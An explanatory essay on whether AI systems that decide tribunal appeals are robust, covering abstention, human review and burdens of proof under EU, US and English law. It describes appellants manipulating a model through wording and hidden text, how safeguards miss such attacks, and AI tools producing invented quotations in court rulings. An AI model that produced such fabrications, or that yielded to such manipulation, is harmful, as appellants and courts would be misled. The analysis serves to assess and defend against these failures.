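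The 99% also includes the appeals that the system sends to a person, which always count as correct because the system keeps both possible outcomes. If it sent half of all appeals to a person, the 400 errors would all fall among the 20,000 it decided, an error rate of 2%. An assessor should therefore ask for the error rate among the cases that the system decides alone, although that rate is also only an average.

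The guarantee holds only if the new appeal's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of the old scores. A change in the law can break this assumption, as can an appellant who chooses her wording to influence the score. Abstention makes such manipulation a little harder but doesn't prevent it. In the toy model, the appellant who "forgot" has a probability of 0.45, so a judge decides her appeal. Changing the word to "overlooked" raises the probability to 0.65, and the appeal still goes to a judge. But if she keeps "forgot" and openly mentions the hospital a second time, the probability is 0.73 and the system rules in her favour.

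If 2,000 people a year who should lose used such a trick, coverage would fall from 99% to about 94%, while a check on the 999 old appeals would still show 99%. The tribunal could recalculate the threshold each month from recent appeals. This would help only if judges decided a random sample of those appeals afresh, including ones where the system was confident. Some appellants might also try to make the system abstain, because waiting for a judge delays when they have to pay.

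*Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* (Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman) cites research by Dahl and colleagues in which a language model's confidence did not indicate whether its answer to a legal question was correct. Coverage would still hold for ordinary appeals if the tribunal used such a model, but achieving it might require sending most of them to judges.

### An honest case unlike earlier ones

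A written rule can catch the most obvious novel cases. If the tribunal sends a judge every appeal under legislation newer than the training data, it will catch all the appeals about the new benefit. An out-of-distribution detector can catch some other novel cases by measuring how much a statement differs from earlier ones.

Neither the detector nor the model's confidence score will help if an unusual case looks ordinary. Suppose an appellant posted her change of income on time to an office that had just closed, and the letter came back after the deadline. Her appeal uses the same vocabulary as everyone else's, so the detector won't flag it, and the model may conclude with high confidence that she reported the change too late.

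Cen and Raghavan (2022) explain in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* that no filter can solve this completely, because anyone who could identify all the exceptions to a rule in advance could correct the rule for them. Rarity in the training data is one of several sources of exceptions they describe. A model may also be too simple to capture a complicated pattern, or two kinds of case may look identical in the information it receives.

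"The Right to Be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule" proposes that a decision-maker shouldn't presume that a generally accurate rule suits a particular person. The decision-maker should impose a serious harm only after taking enough care to exclude the possibility that the person is an exception. How much care is enough depends on the harm, how fully the rule accounts for the person's circumstances, and how much uncertainty remains.

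More detail doesn't always reduce that uncertainty. If a model compares an appellant with similar people in the past, each added detail leaves fewer people who resemble her. Cen and Raghavan also wrote that most such rules have fixed inputs and can't use a new kind of information. That is less true of today's language models, which can read the sentence about the closed office. The responsiveness tests described earlier are meant to check whether they give it the right weight.

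The right concerns how the decision-maker treats someone, so a correct outcome doesn't settle whether it was respected. Cen and Raghavan give the example of a rule that decides by flipping a coin. It will be right for some people, but nobody should use it for a serious decision. Conversely, a system can respect the right and still make a mistake. An obvious objection is that everyone who loses will claim to be an exception. They reply that disliking the result isn't enough, and suggest three stages for a challenge:

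- The person shows that the system took too little account of the harm, her circumstances or the uncertainty.
- The operator can answer that doing better would take excessive resources or harm others disproportionately.
- The person can then propose an alternative that avoids those problems.

The woman with the returned letter could ask that a judge spend half an hour on her file. The tribunal would struggle to call that excessive for one appeal, but giving all 40,000 appeals the same review would use up much of the time it hoped to save.

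The harm is also a reason to use different thresholds for the two outcomes. The tribunal could let the system uphold a demand without a judge only if the appellant's probability of success was below 0.05, instead of 0.30. That would protect more honest people with unusual cases. It would not stop an appellant who cheats, because she is trying to have the demand set aside. The tribunal would need a stricter threshold for that outcome too, and judges would then have to decide still more appeals.

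### What judges do with advice from software

All these layers eventually rely on a person, and there is little direct evidence of how well judges catch a machine's mistakes. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on risk scores in criminal justice, which predict outcomes such as reoffending. It concludes that their effects on bail and sentencing have so far been less impressive than some hoped and less damaging than others feared. It describes research into why judges override the scores as still at an early stage.

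A judge who overrides a system may be wrong to do so. According to Nielsen and colleagues, a study by Angelova and colleagues found that only about 10% of judges outperformed a tool that predicted reoffending. A tribunal that measured only how often its judges overrode the system could mistake bad overrides for careful review.

A large recent experiment had more encouraging results, but it measured something else. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant built for the country's courts, with training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT with a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the course. In districts with a typical share of judges from the first group, courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%.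 Appeals fell slightly, and writing quality rose slightly.

The specific training quadrupled use of the assistant compared with the general course. It also shifted use towards improving and summarising text, and away from open legal questions whose answers take more work to verify. So training can reduce how many errors a judge has to catch. But neither appeal rates nor writing quality measures how often judges accepted a wrong answer, because a well-written judgment can be wrong and a party who doesn't notice the mistake has no reason to appeal.

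Some evidence suggests that judges would find it hard to ignore a wrong answer. Nielsen and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment on sentencing by Spamann and colleagues, in which an arbitrary number influenced judges and students at least as much as precedent did. They also cite Liu and Li's study of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges decided first and then asked a language model for reasons. Deciding first protects the outcome from the model's influence, but Liu and Li warn that the judges could easily overlook errors in reasons that always supported their own view.

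AI's influence could be greatest in hard cases. Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge, spent hours considering whether an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. When dictionaries didn't help, he asked chatbots. Nielsen and colleagues later found that ChatGPT and Gemini disagreed on the question. The researchers suspect that judges turn to AI mostly when the law gives no clear answer, although nobody has tested this. They cite research in which child protection workers relied more on an algorithm when uncertain.

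This matters for abstention, which sends people the cases that are difficult for the model. If the judge sees the model's draft or asks a chatbot for help, she gets AI advice on the cases where it is least likely to be reliable. The tribunal should send these appeals to her without a draft.

### When a reviewer is a real check

Time is the most basic requirement for human review. A judge who decides 400 appeals in a 1,600-hour year spends an average of four hours on each. If the tribunal expects her to approve one of the system's rulings every ten minutes, she can't be doing the same work she does when she decides an appeal herself.

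The tribunal can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting wrong rulings among the real ones, then removing the planted rulings before they reach the parties. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors and do equally well on real ones, they will catch 720 of the system's 1,200 errors a year and leave 480. But they will also reverse some correct rulings. If they reverse 1% of the other 38,800, that adds 388 errors, for a total of 868. If they reverse 2%, the total is 1,256, which is more than the 1,200 with no review. The tribunal therefore also has to measure how often reviewers reverse correct rulings.

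A second test would show how much the draft influences reviewers. The tribunal could randomly split judges into two groups and give both the same case file, but include a wrong draft for only one group. If 35% of the judges with the draft reached the wrong outcome, compared with 10% of those without it, a quarter of the judges who read the draft would have gone wrong because of it.

The test should resemble ordinary work as closely as possible. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge's response to an algorithm's score as depending partly on the design of the experiment, including which cases come with a score. Judges who find a planted error in every tenth file may become more alert than usual.

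The parties can also catch errors. Federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw rulings that contained invented quotations and allegations that nobody had made. *Due Processing*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, reports that litigants pointed out the errors, which it attributes to excessive reliance on automated tools. The tribunal could send its draft rulings to both sides for comment. A person should consider the replies, because Suttle and Lillis found that an objection can make a language model abandon its own ruling.

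An appeal to a higher court comes later and catches fewer mistakes. If the system wrongly rules against 200 people a year and a tenth of them appeal, at least 180 of the mistakes will stand. The benefits agency has lawyers and can compare thousands of rulings, so it is better able to notice when appellants are winning with a trick. An individual sees only her own file, so she is less likely to notice that she lost because of the agency's standard phrases.

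Adding checks helps most when they fail on different statements. Suppose cleaning, a detector and a reviewer each miss 10% of manipulated statements. One manipulation in 1,000 gets past all three if their failures are independent, but one in ten does if they all miss the same ones. Skilful rewording is probably a weakness they share, since it survives cleaning and can make the model confident enough not to abstain. A judge who reads the statement before seeing the system's ruling has the best chance of stopping it, because an adviser who chose the words to suit the model cannot know whether they will also persuade the judge.

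## Who must prove what under existing law

Somebody has to be responsible for supplying evidence of robustness, whether it comes from tests, certificates or safeguards. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is missing, and the standard of proof determines how convincing the evidence must be. Suppose nobody has ever tried to mislead the invented tribunal's system. An appellant who has to prove that the system got her case wrong loses, but if the tribunal has to prove that the system is robust, the tribunal can't use it.

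Legislators and judges designed most of the rules in this table for other problems, such as unreliable expert witnesses or judges with a stake in the case.

| Rule | Who carries the burden | What they must show | How convincingly | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The supplier | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The Act sets no figure | The supplier first, then a national authority |
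| US Rule 702 on expert evidence | The party offering the evidence | Reliable methods, reliably applied | More likely than not | The trial judge |
| US constitutional right to due process | Usually the person challenging the procedure | The procedure is unfair | The court weighs three factors | A court, if someone sues or appeals |
| English presumption that computers work | At first, the party disputing the computer evidence | Some evidence of a malfunction | A low threshold in principle | The trial court |
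| English test for disqualifying a judge | The party who objects | Circumstances that suggest bias | A real possibility | The judge, then an appeal court |

### A burden hidden in the model

The law also sets a burden of proof within each case, and a model can reverse it by accident. Suppose the benefits agency must prove that the appellant, more likely than not, should have noticed the overpayment. If the file contains no evidence either way, the agency should lose. The toy model instead upholds the demand by default when a statement contains none of the words it gives weight to.

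The model's probability estimates how past tribunals would have ruled on a similar statement, so a cut-off of one half is different from the "more likely than not" standard, which concerns whether the facts in this case are true. To check whether the system reverses the burden of proof, an assessor can remove the agency's evidence from some test files. If the system still upholds the agency's demands in those files, it is making appellants prove what the agency should have to prove.

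### The EU AI Act asks the supplier

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring evidence of robustness before a court uses a system. Point 8(a) of Annex III classifies a system as high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. Similar uses in alternative dispute resolution also count. Recital 61 says the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity", but a recital helps courts interpret the Act and doesn't create a prohibition on its own.

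Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. Where appropriate, the supplier must take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err, but the Act sets no limit on how many of these inputs may succeed. Because the Act refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties", a supplier might argue that it doesn't cover a statement that an appellant is authorised to file. That argument would be weak, because most adversarial inputs arrive through a channel the attacker may lawfully use.

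The supplier must write technical documentation showing that its system complies, and for a judicial system, the supplier itself assesses compliance. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently need an outside assessor, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. National authorities can investigate later. The EU's AI Office supervises many systems built on general-purpose models, but the amendment leaves those for the administration of justice to national authorities. Under Article 74 of the Act, the national authorities' supervision may not interfere with judges acting in their judicial capacity.

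Technical standards could make "appropriate" more precise. Under Article 40, a system that follows an officially published standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A sceptical authority would then have to show why the system falls short. The standards are late, and the amendment cites their delay as a reason for postponing the duties. If a standard tested only for known tricks, a supplier could gain the presumption without showing that its system could resist an adaptive attack.

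A supplier that builds on someone else's model may need information it doesn't have. Under Article 25, an operator that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes on the supplier's duties. If the invented tribunal were in the EU and instructed a commercial chatbot to decide appeals, the tribunal would have to demonstrate robustness. The amended article requires the original company to disclose known limitations and failure modes, and to provide access for testing. But these requirements don't apply if the company has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

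### Preparatory tasks and older systems

Article 6(3) exempts a system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence the decision. A system can qualify if it only performs a preparatory task, but never if it profiles people. Anonymising judgments is an administrative task, so it falls outside the category anyway. Summarising evidence for a judge is harder to classify, since a summary can determine what the judge notices. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

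The supplier decides whether the exemption applies, records its reasons and shows them to an authority on request. It must still register the system in an EU database, although Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* reports that it now has to provide less information. The supplier no longer has to include a short summary of why it considers the system exempt. A litigant can therefore find out that a supplier has claimed the exemption, but not necessarily why.

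The amendment moved the start of the duties for judicial AI systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then come under the duties only if their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A system counts as on the market from the date the supplier first sold that type and model. If a supplier sells a system that issues rulings to one court in November 2027, a second court can buy the same system in 2029, and neither court's copy has to comply until August 2030.

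A system intended only for private arbitration has no such final date, so it may never have to comply if its design never changes significantly. This may also give suppliers a reason to leave weaknesses unrepaired, because retraining a model to resist a newly discovered attack could count as a significant change and trigger the full duties.

The Act gives an affected person little evidence directly. Article 86 entitles her to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, but not to the results of the supplier's attack tests.

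### American rules for evidence from a machine

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party offering expert testimony to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods that the expert has reliably applied to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested questions for the trial judge to consider, including whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards govern its use, and whether experts generally accept it.

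Under *Daubert*, courts consider a method's "known or potential" rate of error. A supplier whose system is 97% accurate might report an error rate of 3%, but the word "potential" gives an opponent a reason to ask for the rate when someone is trying to mislead the system. *Artificial Intelligence as Evidence* (Grimm, Grossman and Cormack, 2021) says courts should ask about both the validity and the reliability of AI. Validity is how accurately a system does what its designers intended, and reliability is how consistently it gives accurate results in the same or substantially similar circumstances. Reliability is close to robustness, although rewording a statement to fool a model may mean that the circumstances are no longer substantially similar.

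Rule 702 is less clear when no expert testifies. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a facial recognition result presented by someone who only ran the software. Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee that drafted a new Rule 707 to cover such evidence. The first version applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated" output offered without an expert. The committee published it in August 2025, held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026).

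Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and the committee's revision covers only artificial intelligence. The party offering the output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The draft's explanatory note tells judges to consider, among other things:

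- whether the training data represents the people involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit its output
- whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether they and the opposing party have access
- whether the opposing party has enough information about how and why it works

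According to the note, if nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, a judge should usually find that the party hasn't shown it to be reliable. An expert could overcome that finding by describing the training and presenting validation studies. The invented tribunal could ask its supplier for the same material. To establish "sufficiently similar circumstances", it should insist on tests that use statements people wrote to influence the model.

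Rule 707 is still a proposal. In May 2026 the committee decided to study it further and consult technology experts in the autumn. *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026), a commentary from the law firm Proskauer, reports that the body overseeing the committee agreed in June. It also reports that the Department of Justice thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs. Other commenters, including the American Civil Liberties Union, told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

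The committee's working draft on deepfakes divides the burden differently. A party who calls a recording fake would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to show that the recording is more likely than not authentic. This would spare honest parties from defending every recording, while still requiring them to answer well-supported challenges. A tribunal could adopt a similar rule for its own AI system. For example, if an appellant showed that reversing the order of the documents changed her result, the tribunal would have to justify the ruling without relying on the model.

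### Evidence rules don't choose the judge

These evidence rules govern what a judge or jury may hear, not who decides the case. If the benefits agency offered the output of the tribunal's system as evidence in a federal trial, the agency would have to prove that the system was reliable. If the court gave the same system the more powerful role of deciding the case, neither Rule 702 nor the draft Rule 707 would require that proof, because the output would be the ruling and not evidence.

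The gap makes sense when the judge is human, because she has to give reasons that a higher court can review, even though a party can't cross-examine her about how she reached her conclusion. An AI decision-maker's written reasons may not reveal that a phrase with no legal meaning changed the outcome.

Federal agencies have separate rules for "high-impact" AI, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place, including testing before use, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency that can't examine a supplier's model directly has to test it another way, such as by sending it queries. The memorandum sets no maximum failure rate, and an agency's own chief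 AI officer can waive a practice.

These rules cover executive agencies, not the courts. In the United States, administrative law judges hear Social Security appeals within an agency, so an American version of the hypothetical tribunal might have to follow the memorandum. A federal trial court using the same system would not have to.

### Due process weighs the cost of more proof

The US Constitution prohibits the government from depriving someone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court considered whether officials could stop a man's disability benefits before holding an oral hearing. It weighed three factors: the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrong decision and how much an added safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including cost. The Court allowed officials to stop the payments first because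 the man could have a hearing afterwards.

An example shows how this legal test could work, although courts don't apply it as a formula. Suppose an independent attack test of the tribunal's system costs £150,000 and would prevent 100 wrongful demands in its first year, averaging £2,000 each. It would save appellants £200,000, so it looks worthwhile. Now suppose the attack test would reveal only that the system always fails on one rare type of appeal, which arises 40 times a year. Preventing those errors would save £80,000, so the cost weighs against the attack test, even though all 40 people would otherwise lose wrongly.

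*Mathews* largely accepts that result. The Court said the right procedure depends on the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". *Mathews* is therefore a weak basis for demanding robustness to unusual cases, and it conflicts with Cen and Raghavan's argument that a decision-maker should take care to rule out the possibility that someone is an exception.

The opinion also shows how much an error rate depends on the choice of cases. The parties proposed reversal rates ranging from 3.3%, counting all decisions, to 58.6%, counting only those that people appealed after an internal review. The Court thought statistics alone rarely measured fairness satisfactorily. An assessor who gets a single error rate from a supplier therefore needs to know which cases it covers.

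Due process also doesn't cover some manipulation, because it protects people and companies from the government. If an appellant uses a trick to avoid repaying a government agency, the agency loses money but can't claim that the tribunal denied it due process. The right is more useful to an appellant who suspects that the agency's standard phrases influence the model.

### Two challenges to secret scores

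In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a sentence influenced by COMPAS, commercial software that estimates the risk of reoffending. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and the judge mentioned his high-risk scores when refusing probation. The company kept the scoring method secret, and Loomis argued that this prevented him from checking whether the scores were accurate.

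The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the public records and his own questionnaire answers, and that the trial judge had other reasons for the sentence. Loomis also objected that the software took his sex into account, but he had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge had actually relied on it, and he failed. The court ruled that COMPAS scores can't determine a sentence in future cases, and that reports containing them must warn judges that the method is secret and that there was then no validation study on Wisconsin's population.

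That reasoning offers little support for an AI decision-maker, because the AI's output determines the result. But it shows how a court can allow a tool without a local validation study as long as a person remains responsible for the decision. The warnings help only if they change how judges use the scores, and the court had no evidence that they would.

Teachers in Houston were more successful. Their school district used scores from a private company to decide which teachers were ineffective and could lose their jobs. The company calculated the scores from students' test results with secret software, and the teachers couldn't reproduce them. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court refused to dismiss their claim that using the scores this way denied them due process. A teacher could lose her job because of an error in the data or code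 that she had no meaningful way to find. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

The teachers didn't have to show that any particular score was wrong. Being unable to check the scores was enough for their claim to continue. The case has limited force as precedent because it was one trial court's ruling before final judgment. It also concerned whether the company had calculated the scores correctly. If the invented tribunal let an appellant rerun its model on her statement and she got the same answer, she still wouldn't know whether a harmless rewording would have changed it.

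### When the law presumes that a computer works

England shows what can happen when the burden of proof falls on the person whom a system harms. Until 2000, anyone who wanted to use a computer record as evidence had to satisfy section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. According to Baroness Chakrabarti in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), they had to show that the computer had not been used improperly, had been working properly at all material times, and had no fault that could have affected its output. Parliament repealed the section on the recommendation of the Law Commission, which advises on law reform.

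Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. In principle it takes little to rebut the presumption. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* adds that after a successful challenge, the party relying on the computer's output must prove that it is reliable, and a prosecutor must prove this to the criminal standard.

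A low threshold doesn't help someone who can't get the evidence needed to meet it. The Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often prosecuted the sub-postmaster who ran the branch. Seema Misra's lawyers repeatedly sought more of Horizon's records for her 2010 trial. Judges refused to halt the case, a jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant.

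In December 2019 the High Court ruled on Horizon itself in *Bates v Post Office (No 6)*, finding that bugs could create false shortfalls and that the system's original version was "not remotely robust". By then the sub-postmasters had the resources of a group lawsuit, with expert witnesses and hundreds of claimants. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute.

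The presumption was one cause, but the Court of Appeal also found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's faults properly or disclose what it knew. The two problems reinforced each other because the presumption required sub-postmasters to raise evidence of a fault, and the Post Office and Fujitsu had that evidence. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in law enforcement, cites the sub-postmasters' inability to rebut the presumption as a reason to shift the burden to software developers and the prosecution.

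An appellant at the invented tribunal would be in a similar position if she had to show that its model was faulty, because she would see only her own file and the supplier would have the test results.

### Why restoring the old rule would not be enough

Reform has been slow. The government asked for evidence about the presumption in January 2025, after the Horizon convictions had exposed what it called the rule's "limitations", the Law Gazette reported. In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69, but withdrew the amendment after the minister suggested there might be another way forward. *Victims and Courts Bill*, a briefing from the law reform charity JUSTICE, supported new admissibility requirements. Later that month another minister, Lord Stockwood, said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial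 legal presumption on computer evidence*.

Section 69 put the burden on the right party but required little proof. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills and central computer had been working properly. She knew how they operated but was not a computer expert. The invented tribunal could easily satisfy a rule that only required someone there to confirm that its system was running normally.

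A deeper problem with applying such a rule to AI is that a system's decisions can be easy to manipulate even when its computer is working properly. Horizon's bugs made it do something its designers hadn't intended, but a classifier that changes its ruling because an appellant writes "overlooked" instead of "forgot" is still calculating correctly, so its computer would pass a test for malfunctions. The party relying on an AI system would need to show both that it was working and how it performs on unusual and adversarial inputs.

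One English judgment goes further than the presumption. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered police use of facial recognition cameras in public. The court held that the police had broken the law, even though nobody had proved that the software was less accurate for women or ethnic minorities. The Equality Act requires public authorities to consider such effects, and the police had not taken reasonable steps to check for them. The manufacturer had refused to share details of its training data for commercial reasons. The court said that this might be understandable, but it didn't relieve the police of their duty.

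An authority that buys software for a tribunal could face a similar duty to look for unequal error rates, but *Bridges* doesn't create a general duty to test for manipulation. The Equality Act also exempts judicial functions, so a ministry may have to investigate a system before buying it, while the tribunal that uses it to decide appeals has no such duty.

### Judges step down without proof of a wrong result

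The law is more cautious about human judges. In England, the test from *Porter v Magill* (2001) is whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias. A US federal statute requires judges to step aside whenever someone might reasonably question their impartiality. The objecting party has to identify the circumstances that raise the doubt, but doesn't have to show that the judge was actually biased or that the decision was wrong.

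The House of Lords set aside one of its own rulings on this basis. In 1998 it held by three votes to two that the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet had no immunity from arrest. Lord Hoffmann, one of the majority, chaired a charity closely linked to Amnesty International, which had taken part in the case. Nobody alleged that he had actually been biased, but the Lords ordered a new hearing. A different panel again ruled against Pinochet, although on far fewer charges.

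The US Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal* (2009). A coal company was appealing a $50 million verdict, and its chairman spent $3 million to help elect a judge to the court that would hear the appeal. The judge refused to step aside and joined a 3–2 majority for the company. The Supreme Court held that the risk of bias was too great for due process, without finding that the judge was biased.

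Under these tests, an appellant before the invented tribunal could object without proving that her own ruling was wrong. Suppose the benefits agency had paid for the system's training, or had a private copy for testing the agency's standard phrases. An informed observer could reasonably think the system might favour the agency. The tribunal would then have a good reason not to use it, whatever its accuracy score.

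The comparison with judges supports requiring a model to be independent more strongly than it supports requiring it to be robust in general. Courts don't disqualify a judge for being inconsistent or easily persuaded, and they presume that judges are impartial until someone gives a reason for doubt. A model that changes its ruling when the documents arrive in a different order, but favours neither side overall, is unreliable rather than biased. Disqualifying a tribunal's only model could also stop 40,000 cases, while replacing a judge affects one. If the tribunal didn't have enough judges to take over those cases, it would be under pressure to reject even a sound objection.

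### Two meanings of "reliable"

Two legal systems may both require a court's AI to be reliable but require different evidence of it. In *Same Words, Different Worlds*, Lim and Akdemir (2026) compared guidelines, case law and policy documents from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia with those from China. They conclude that common-law courts understand reliability as accuracy in the individual case. The parties test that accuracy by challenging each other, and courts punish misconduct afterwards, as the Connecticut court did with Elliott's hidden text. Chinese courts understand reliability as a property of the whole system, which central authorities oversee.

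The same division affects transparency, which in common-law countries helps a party contest a decision and in China lets supervisors see what a court is doing. Lim and Akdemir warn that countries could adopt the same international standard, believing they had agreed on a safeguard, then apply it in ways that give people no meaningful protection.

The contrast is useful, but it doesn't fit every common-law rule. Under *Mathews*, courts judge a procedure by how it works in most cases, which is much closer to the systemic view, while under Rule 702 they consider whether a method works in the case at hand. The evidence for the contrast comes from legal texts and scholarship, so it shows how courts understand reliability but not which approach catches more errors.

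The distinction matters when a supplier offers one country's approval as evidence in another. Suppose a central authority has checked a system on a million past cases and found that it rarely departs from normal results. This is good evidence that the system is consistent across ordinary cases, but little evidence of how it would handle an appellant whose letter came back from a closed office, or a lawyer who has spent a week finding wording that makes the model more likely to decide for the client. A common-law court would still need to give the parties a way to test the system on their own files.

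## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

An assessor for the invented tribunal could have a threat model, results from attack tests, certificates for some rulings and figures on how often reviewers catch mistakes. The assessor still needs a way to decide whether this evidence is enough to permit the system's use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power organise such evidence in an assurance case, which they call a safety case when the danger is physical harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal version to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and describes it as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting.

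*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists the parts of an assurance case. A claim, such as "The train is safe", attributes a property to something. Evidence establishes facts relevant to the claim, and an argument connects those facts to the claim. A defeater is a doubt that could undermine any of these. *CoDefeater* (2024) points out that the smaller claims in an assurance case usually support the main one without making it certain.

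### A short case for the invented tribunal

The main claim could be that in the system's first year, manipulation and unusual facts will cause no more than 400 wrongful outcomes in appeals under current legislation. That is 1% of the tribunal's 40,000 appeals. The argument is that the claim holds if all six steps in the table hold. The test results are illustrative.

| Step | Evidence | Doubt left open |
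| --- | --- | --- |
| The threat model covers the people likely to manipulate the system | An outside security team reviewed it | Somebody may invent a new method |
| Few attacks change the ruling | Testers had 1,000 attempts at each of 300 appeals that should fail, and won 15 | A more skilled team might win more |
| Safeguards catch at least half of the successful attacks | Cleaning and reviewers stopped 60 of 100 planted ones | Careful rewording may get past both |
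| Unusual honest appeals reach a judge | A rule for new legislation, and tests on clear cases | An unusual appeal can look ordinary |
| **Weakest step:** attacks after launch will be about as common and as skilful as the tribunal assumed | A survey of résumés and some incidents in other courts | Nobody has seen how these appellants and advisers behave when a model decides |
| The tribunal will notice a failure and stop in time | A monthly audit, with judges available to take over | The judges may not recognise the manipulation |

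The weakest step relies on evidence about job applicants and a few litigants elsewhere, while most of the other steps have evidence from the tribunal's own system. The tribunal can't collect better evidence for the weakest step until it starts using the system.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains how to handle such a doubt, using the example of a claim that monitoring will detect every new kind of cyberattack within a day. The developer can answer the doubt, reduce it or record it as a residual doubt. If nobody can reduce a significant residual doubt, the safety case has failed. The tribunal could reduce its doubt by starting with 2,000 appeals instead of 40,000. Someone must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Feakins and colleagues call this person the risk owner.

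They also warn of "paper safety", in which the document becomes a formality for approving a decision already made. The people who write the tribunal's case will probably want the system to launch, so the tribunal should pay somebody else to fill in the column of doubts.

### How the doubts combine

Suppose the assessor is 95% confident in each of the six steps. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) multiplies these confidence levels, which gives 0.95^6, or about 74%, for the main claim. A more cautious method adds the doubts. Six doubts of 5% total 30%, which leaves at least 70% confidence. Under the multiplication method, the assessor would need just over 99% confidence in every step to be 95% confident in the main claim.

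If confidence in the weakest step is only 60%, the product falls to 46%. Even certainty about the other five steps would raise the product only to 60%. *Assurance 2.0* calls confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon for this reason. If a supplier offers another 10,000 tests of the model, they will probably strengthen a step that isn't the weakest.

These percentages are judgments, and two careful assessors could choose different ones. The arithmetic is still useful because it reveals when a case that sounds convincing at every step is more likely than not to fail somewhere. But the arithmetic doesn't show how much confidence the tribunal needs. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) treats how much confidence a decision requires as a separate question from how much an argument provides.

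### From 10 wrongful outcomes to 6,480

The assessor can estimate the residual risk from manipulation by multiplying four numbers:

wrongful outcomes = cases × share attacked × success rate × share uncaught.

Suppose people attack 1% of the 40,000 appeals, 5% of attacks succeed and the safeguards miss half of those. That gives 40,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 10 wrongful outcomes a year, and the main claim holds easily. If people instead attack 20% of appeals, 90% of attacks succeed and the safeguards miss 90% of those, there are 6,480 wrongful outcomes a year and the claim fails badly.

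"Share uncaught" has to mean the share of successful attacks that the safeguards miss. Suppose 300 appellants use hidden text, three of them fool the model, and the safeguards catch all three. Another 100 have a specialist reword their statements, 60 fool the model, and the safeguards catch six. The safeguards have missed 54 of 63 successful attacks, or 86%, and the formula gives 54 wrongful outcomes. Suppose also that, counting failed attempts, the safeguards detected 270 of the 300 hidden texts but only 10 of the 100 rewordings, so they missed 30% of all attempts. An assessor who used 30% would get 19 wrongful outcomes instead of 54, because the attacks that work best are also the hardest to notice.

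Honest but unusual appeals need a separate calculation. If 0.5% of appeals are unusual, and the system gets 40% of those wrong, and nobody catches 75% of the errors, that adds 60 wrongful outcomes.

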